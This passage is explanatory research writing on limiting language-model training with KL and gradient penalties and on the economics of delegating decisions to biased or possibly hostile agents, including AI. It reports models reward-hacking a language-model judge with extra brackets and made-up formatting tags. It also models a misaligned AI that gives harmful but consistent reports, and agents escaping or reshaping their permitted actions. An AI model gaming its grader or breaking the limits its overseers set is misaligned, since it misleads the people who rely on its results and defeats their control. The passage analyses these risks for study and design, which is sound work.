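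The penalty may also fail to prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model without step-by-step reasoning judged the answers during training. Models trained with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all exploited this judge about as much as a model trained with no penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes another weakness that arises when training rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The penalty adds up over tokens, so the model can earn the reward with little penalty by changing only the few tokens of the final answer and leaving its reasoning almost unchanged.

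Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from fixed rules that checked correctness and format, or from a language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
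|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When fixed rules supplied the reward, the KL penalty did not help and made the smaller model worse. When the judge supplied it, the larger model did far worse after training without the penalty than before training. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. These results support dropping the KL penalty when the reward is reliable, but not when another model supplies it.

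Even with a perfect checker, training may settle on a narrow range of answers. If every correct answer earns 1, all models that always answer correctly get the same score, however varied their answers are. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites growing evidence that such training makes models more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. A KL penalty breaks the tie by selecting the mix of correct answers closest to the reference model's.

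The reference model's mix of accepted answers is not always the best one. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as they did in the reference model. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty reduced that share on its own, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

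Some developers instead limit how fast the model changes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current one, to prevent sudden collapse. This does not cap the total distance from the starting point, so the limits on average error derived above no longer apply to the whole run. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resetting the reference often gave better results than keeping it fixed. On a summarisation task, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written reference from 62% to 78% for a model with one billion parameters, but made no difference for one with 1.5 billion.

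The gradient penalty, which gave the best results in the table, penalises the squared slope of the average stated reward with respect to the model's parameters. This steers training away from sharp peaks but does not limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a sharp peak often marks an error in the reward, because small changes to an answer rarely change its true quality much. In a test on general instructions, a model with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 59% of the time with this penalty, 53% with a KL penalty and 44% with neither.

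All of these models are small by current standards. The argument also fails if the stated reward is wrong across a wide, flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could draw training towards such a region.

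## Delegating to an agent with different aims

A developer who limits how far training can move a language model also chooses the reward. In many other situations, the person who sets the limits does not control the objective. A legislature that asks specialists to draft a bill cannot change what they want and may have no legal way to pay them for a good result. It can only decide which bills it would accept.

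Economists call the person who sets the limits the principal and the person who acts within them the agent. This principal can't offer a price, as Weitzman's regulator could. The agent knows more about the situation, so a tight limit wastes that knowledge, while a loose one lets the agent pursue aims the principal doesn't share.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the formal problem to Bengt Holmström in 1977. The principal knows only how likely each state of the world, θ, is, and chooses a delegation set, D, of permitted actions. The agent then observes θ and takes the action in D it likes best. The principal could instead ask the agent to report θ and promise a particular action for each report, but the agent would give whichever report led to the promised action it liked best. The principal's problem therefore reduces to choosing a set, as *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and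 Matouschek, 2008) explains.

### One decision with a cap

In the standard example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The principal wants the action to equal θ and loses the square of any difference. The agent also has squared losses but wants the action to equal θ + b, where the bias b is positive. In the quadratic model's terms, the curvature is 2 and the slope error is 2b, so the error shifts the action by b.

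If the agent can take any action, it always chooses θ + b, and the principal's loss is b². If the principal allows only one action, the best one to allow is ½, and the average loss is the variance of θ, 1/12.

A cap does better than either when b is below ½. Moving the cap slightly changes the action only in the states where the cap binds, so the best cap is the action the principal would choose knowing only that the state is one of those. If the cap starts to bind at θ̂, Ball and Gao's condition for the best cap becomes:

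θ̂ + b = average of θ over the states above θ̂

With uniform states, the average is (1 + θ̂)/2. This gives θ̂ = 1 − 2b and a cap of 1 − b. The error is b in every state below θ̂, and above it the error falls steadily from b to −b. The expected loss is:

b²(1 − 2b) + ⅔b³ = b² − 4b³/3

| Bias, b | Full freedom | No freedom | Cap at 1 − b | States where the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.0087 | 20% |
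| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 | 0.0747 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 100% |

When b is 0.25, the cap is 0.75 and binds only when θ is above 0.5. In lower states the agent's favourite action is below the cap, so the agent still chooses an action 0.25 too high. These states account for three-quarters of the remaining loss. A lower cap would correct the bias in more states, but it would also increase the loss from excluding good actions, since even a cap of 0.75 rules out the best action whenever θ is above 0.75.

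### When a single interval is best

The principal could also ban some actions in the middle of the range. Suppose there is a gap of width 2g in the delegation set. An agent whose favourite action falls inside the gap moves to the nearer end of it. If f is the probability density of the states affected and f′ is its slope, a narrow gap changes the principal's expected loss by about:

⅔g³(f + bf′)

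With uniform states, f′ is zero and the gap does harm, because it pushes as many actions up as down, which adds variation without changing the average bias. With b = 0.25, banning actions between 0.4 and 0.6 raises the loss from 0.0417 to 0.0423. But if lower states are much more common, the gap pushes more actions down than up, which offsets some of the bias.

A gap therefore helps only if the density falls fast enough that f′/f is below −1/b. Ball and Gao use the opposite inequality as their condition for an interval to be best when the bias is constant. Between θ = 0 and θ = 1, the density could fall by a factor of up to about 55 with b = 0.25, or about 22,000 with b = 0.1, without making a gap worthwhile.

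Alonso and Matouschek allow the bias to vary with the state. Their condition uses the "backward bias", T(θ), which is the probability that the state is at most θ, multiplied by the agent's favourite action in state θ minus the average of the principal's favourite actions over all states up to θ. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their result that if T is strictly convex, the best delegation set contains no decision, one decision or an interval. In the uniform example, T is ½θ² + bθ, which is strictly convex. Alonso and Matouschek also give a necessary and sufficient condition for an interval to be best with squared losses, and show that it holds when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

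When the agent's bias changes a lot with the state, the best set of allowed actions may contain only two. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions under which the best set is two intervals with a gap between them.

A gap can also encourage the agent to learn about the situation. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out knowing as little about θ as the principal and chooses how much effort to put into discovering it. If the bias is small enough, the best set has a cap and a gap around the action the agent would choose without learning anything. The gap makes staying uninformed worse for the agent. For a range of assumptions about how burdensome effort is, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Without information, the biased agent and the principal favour different actions, so banning the agent's favourite hurts the principal less.

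All these sets depend on how likely each state is. If the principal doesn't know these probabilities, a fixed cap guarantees very little. With a cap of 1 − b, the loss in every low state is still b², the same as under full freedom. *Random Cap* (2026) shows that drawing the cap at random can give the best guarantee, though the result assumes squared losses and a constant bias. If the bias varies with the state, the principal may need to randomise a lower bound as well. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), some of the best random sets also need a gap.

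### When the principal does not know the bias

A legislature may not know how far a committee's views differ from its own. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies a principal who knows only the probability of each possible bias. The state θ is uniformly distributed, the bias is independent of it, and no agent prefers a lower action than the principal does. The agent knows its own bias before it observes θ, so the principal can offer a menu of delegation sets and have the agent pick one before learning the state.

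The principal wants to give more biased agents a lower cap. But an agent who can choose between two caps will always take the higher one, because it permits everything the lower one does. To make a high cap unattractive to the more biased agents, the principal has to pair it with a gap in the permitted actions. Less biased agents may accept the gap because they sometimes want the low actions beneath it. More biased agents rarely want those, so they prefer an unbroken interval with a lower cap. So the less biased agents choose the set with the more extreme actions.

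The gap makes the agent's actions more variable, which hurts the principal more when losses grow faster than the size of the error. If losses were proportional to the size of the error, a gap would not hurt the principal. Tanner proved that if the principal's objective is sufficiently concave, the best policy is one cap for all agents, regardless of the number of agent types or their probabilities. With a less concave objective, the principal does better with a menu.

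With squared losses, the same calculation as before gives a best single cap of 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided that no agent is so biased that the cap binds in every state. If biases of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, the best single cap is about 0.78 and the expected loss is 0.033. A principal who could see the bias would set caps of 0.9 and 0.7 and lose 0.031 on average, while giving the agent full freedom would raise the expected loss to 0.05. Not knowing the bias therefore adds little to the loss here. The model leaves out agents who want too little, and a cap would not restrain them.

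### One limit on several decisions

Many agents make a series of similar decisions, as when a manager rates every member of a team. Suppose there are n decisions with independent uniform states, and the agent wants each action to be b higher than the principal does. The principal can require the actions to average ½ instead of capping each one.

As with equal errors under a fixed budget, the agent's bias then has no effect on its choices. The agent chooses θᵢ + ½ − θ̄ for each decision i, where θ̄ is the average state. The remaining loss per decision is the variance of θ̄, which is 1/(12n). The table shows the average loss per decision when b is 0.25.

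| Number of decisions | Separate caps at 0.75 | Average fixed at ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 |
| 10 | 0.0417 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.0417 | 0.0008 |

When an agent makes many decisions, a separate cap on each does worse than a shared limit, because each cap still allows the full bias in low states and blocks some justified actions in high ones. A shared limit lets the agent take a high action where it is needed, as long as it takes lower ones elsewhere.

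A ceiling on the average works slightly better than requiring an exact average, because the agent can leave some of the total unused when most states are low. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) showed that when each decision has a constant bias, a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions may be exactly optimal. More generally, suitable caps bring the principal close to the best possible payoff when there are many independent decisions.

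The weights matter when the biases differ. Suppose the agent wants one action to be 0.1 too high and another to be 0.4 too high. If the principal fixes the unweighted sum of the two, the agent shifts 0.15 from the first to the second. If the principal instead gives the second action four times the weight of the first, this shift disappears because the weights are proportional to the biases.

The states also need to be independent, or nearly so. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, fixing the average of 100 decisions would lose about 0.042 per decision, no better than separate caps, because the right average would vary too much from one occasion to the next.

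Ball and Gao cite work by Kleiner (2022) that extends a similar setting to many dimensions, where the set of permitted combinations can have almost any shape. Searching through these shapes directly is difficult, but with squared losses we can describe each set by the payoff it gives the agent in each state. Apart from a term that no action affects, each action's payoff is linear in the state. The agent picks the action with the highest payoff, so its payoff is convex in the state and never exceeds what it would get with full freedom. The principal can therefore search for the best such function without assuming in advance that the limits are separate caps or a shared total.

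A limit on one activity can also restrain another. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) studied an agent who divides a fixed amount of resources among several categories, each with its own floor or cap. The best policy can limit categories on which the principal and the agent agree. For example, a floor on equipment spending leaves less money for the travel that a manager overvalues.

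### An AI that may be hostile

In the models so far, the agent's aims differ from the principal's in a known direction. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI that either shares the designer's aims completely or wants the opposite. The designer decides which patients get a risky treatment, gaining 1 for each treated patient who needs it and losing 1 for each who does not. Historical data show the share p of patients who need the treatment, but not which ones.

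The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups, and the AI reports how many in each group need treatment. Its report must agree with the historical data. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one gives whichever report does the most harm among those that agree with the data.

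Suppose that 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 10% of all patients. The AI can get that 10% treated but not the other 90%, because the designer would have to believe that at least 45% of all patients needed treatment, and only 30% do. The payoff from treating the smaller group ranges from 0.1, if everyone in it needs treatment, to −0.1, if no one does. The limit on the AI's influence therefore works like a cap on the number of patients it can affect.

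If p is below one-third, raising this share (up to p) improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount. A designer who thinks the AI is more likely to be aligned than not should therefore choose the full share p, and otherwise should give the AI no information. An intermediate share makes sense for a designer who will accept only a limited amount of harm. In the uniform example, by contrast, an intermediate limit was best on average because the losses were squared.

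The choice is less extreme when p is between one-third and two-thirds. Suppose p is 40% and the attribute separates 40% of patients from the other 60%. A misaligned AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and that no one in the smaller group does. This report agrees with the historical data, but it may lead the designer to treat 60% of patients, none of whom need it. The misreport no longer works if the smaller group contains slightly less than 20% of patients.

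| Share the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The designer can do better if they know something about how informative an attribute could be. When p is at most one-third, the ideal attribute for a moderately cautious designer could prove that some patients need treatment but never that others don't. With such an attribute, even if a misaligned AI directs treatment to the wrong patients, some of them will benefit. When p is 30%, using the AI is worthwhile until the chance of misalignment reaches about 71%, instead of 50%.

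Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to future work. Their best and worst cases assume the most and least favourable true relationship between the attribute and the need for treatment, so typical gains and losses could be smaller.

### Weighing misalignment against accuracy and reach

An agent with somewhat different aims may still be worth using if it is well informed or has better options. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's alignment, its accuracy and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. The paper assumes that the principal (the one delegating) and the agent both maximise expected utility, and that the principal may be unsure of the agent's beliefs and values.

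To be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent with the same values, a principal must "totally trust" the agent, meaning that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, the principal must expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues proved that when their values may differ, willingness to delegate every decision requires the principal to come to agree with the agent's preferences between acts on learning the agent's beliefs and values.

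Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 to her. She always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two wrong values. If he shared her aims, delegating would earn her 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to overvalue opening the box by 4 or to undervalue it by 3, which lowers her average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues' score for Bob leaves out two of his correct decisions, which makes the gap look larger than it is.)

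In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can reach two good boxes that Alice can't. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 by delegating. She would still gain by delegating if Bob charged a fee of 1.

Giving an agent more options can also do harm, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Bob could reach a sixth box that was worth −10 to Alice, and someone else was paying him to open it. Her average would fall to about −0.08, even though he handled the other five exactly as she wanted.

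### When the agent can change its own action set

Most of these results assume that the agent stays within the set, but some agents in earlier examples escaped a playing area or extended their own time limit. We can test how much each result depends on this assumption.

In the uniform example with b = 0.25, the agent gains most from breaking the cap when θ is highest. If the penalty for breaking the cap is 0.0625, the agent will break it whenever θ is above 0.75. The principal's loss then rises from 0.0417 to 0.0521, so half the cap's benefit remains. Even if the agent always ignores the cap, the loss only returns to 0.0625, its level without a cap, because the agent still wants an action fairly close to the right one.

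If the agent is more biased, with b = 2, the principal should allow only the action ½, for an expected loss of 0.083. An agent that escapes this limit causes a loss of 4, so even a 2% chance of escape nearly doubles the expected loss. As the agent's aims move further from the principal's, the limit matters more, and the agent has more to gain by breaking it.

A required average across many decisions has a similar weakness. With 100 decisions and a bias of 0.25, an agent gains about 6.25 by escaping the average, compared with at most 0.25 by escaping a single separate cap. Escaping the average also raises the principal's loss per decision from 0.0008 to 0.0625. A principal who replaces 100 caps with one required average therefore has more reason to make sure the agent can't escape it.

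In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the cap on harm depends on the designer controlling the attribute. When 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 10%, the worst payoff is −0.1. If a misaligned AI could choose its own attribute, it could report that half of a group containing 60% of patients need treatment and that no one else does. The report would agree with the historical data, and the worst payoff would be −0.6. An AI that could order treatments itself could treat everyone who did not need treatment, for a payoff of −0.7.

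Herrmann and colleagues' rule for a particular kind of decision still applies, because it already allows for an agent that faces different problems from the principal. But the principal has to estimate which acts the agent could make available to itself, as well as those it has now. This may be hard when the agent knows more about what is possible. Auster and Pavoni's *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* gives conditions under which an agent gains by keeping the principal unaware of relevant options. The principal then loses more by restricting the agent, and the agent benefits more from its private knowledge.

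The agent may also be able to affect how likely each state is, as in Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon's *Delegation with Endogenous States*. In the uniform example, an agent that made low states more common would reduce the value of a cap at 1 − b without ever exceeding it. If θ were always below 1 − 2b, the cap would never bind and the principal would lose b² every time.
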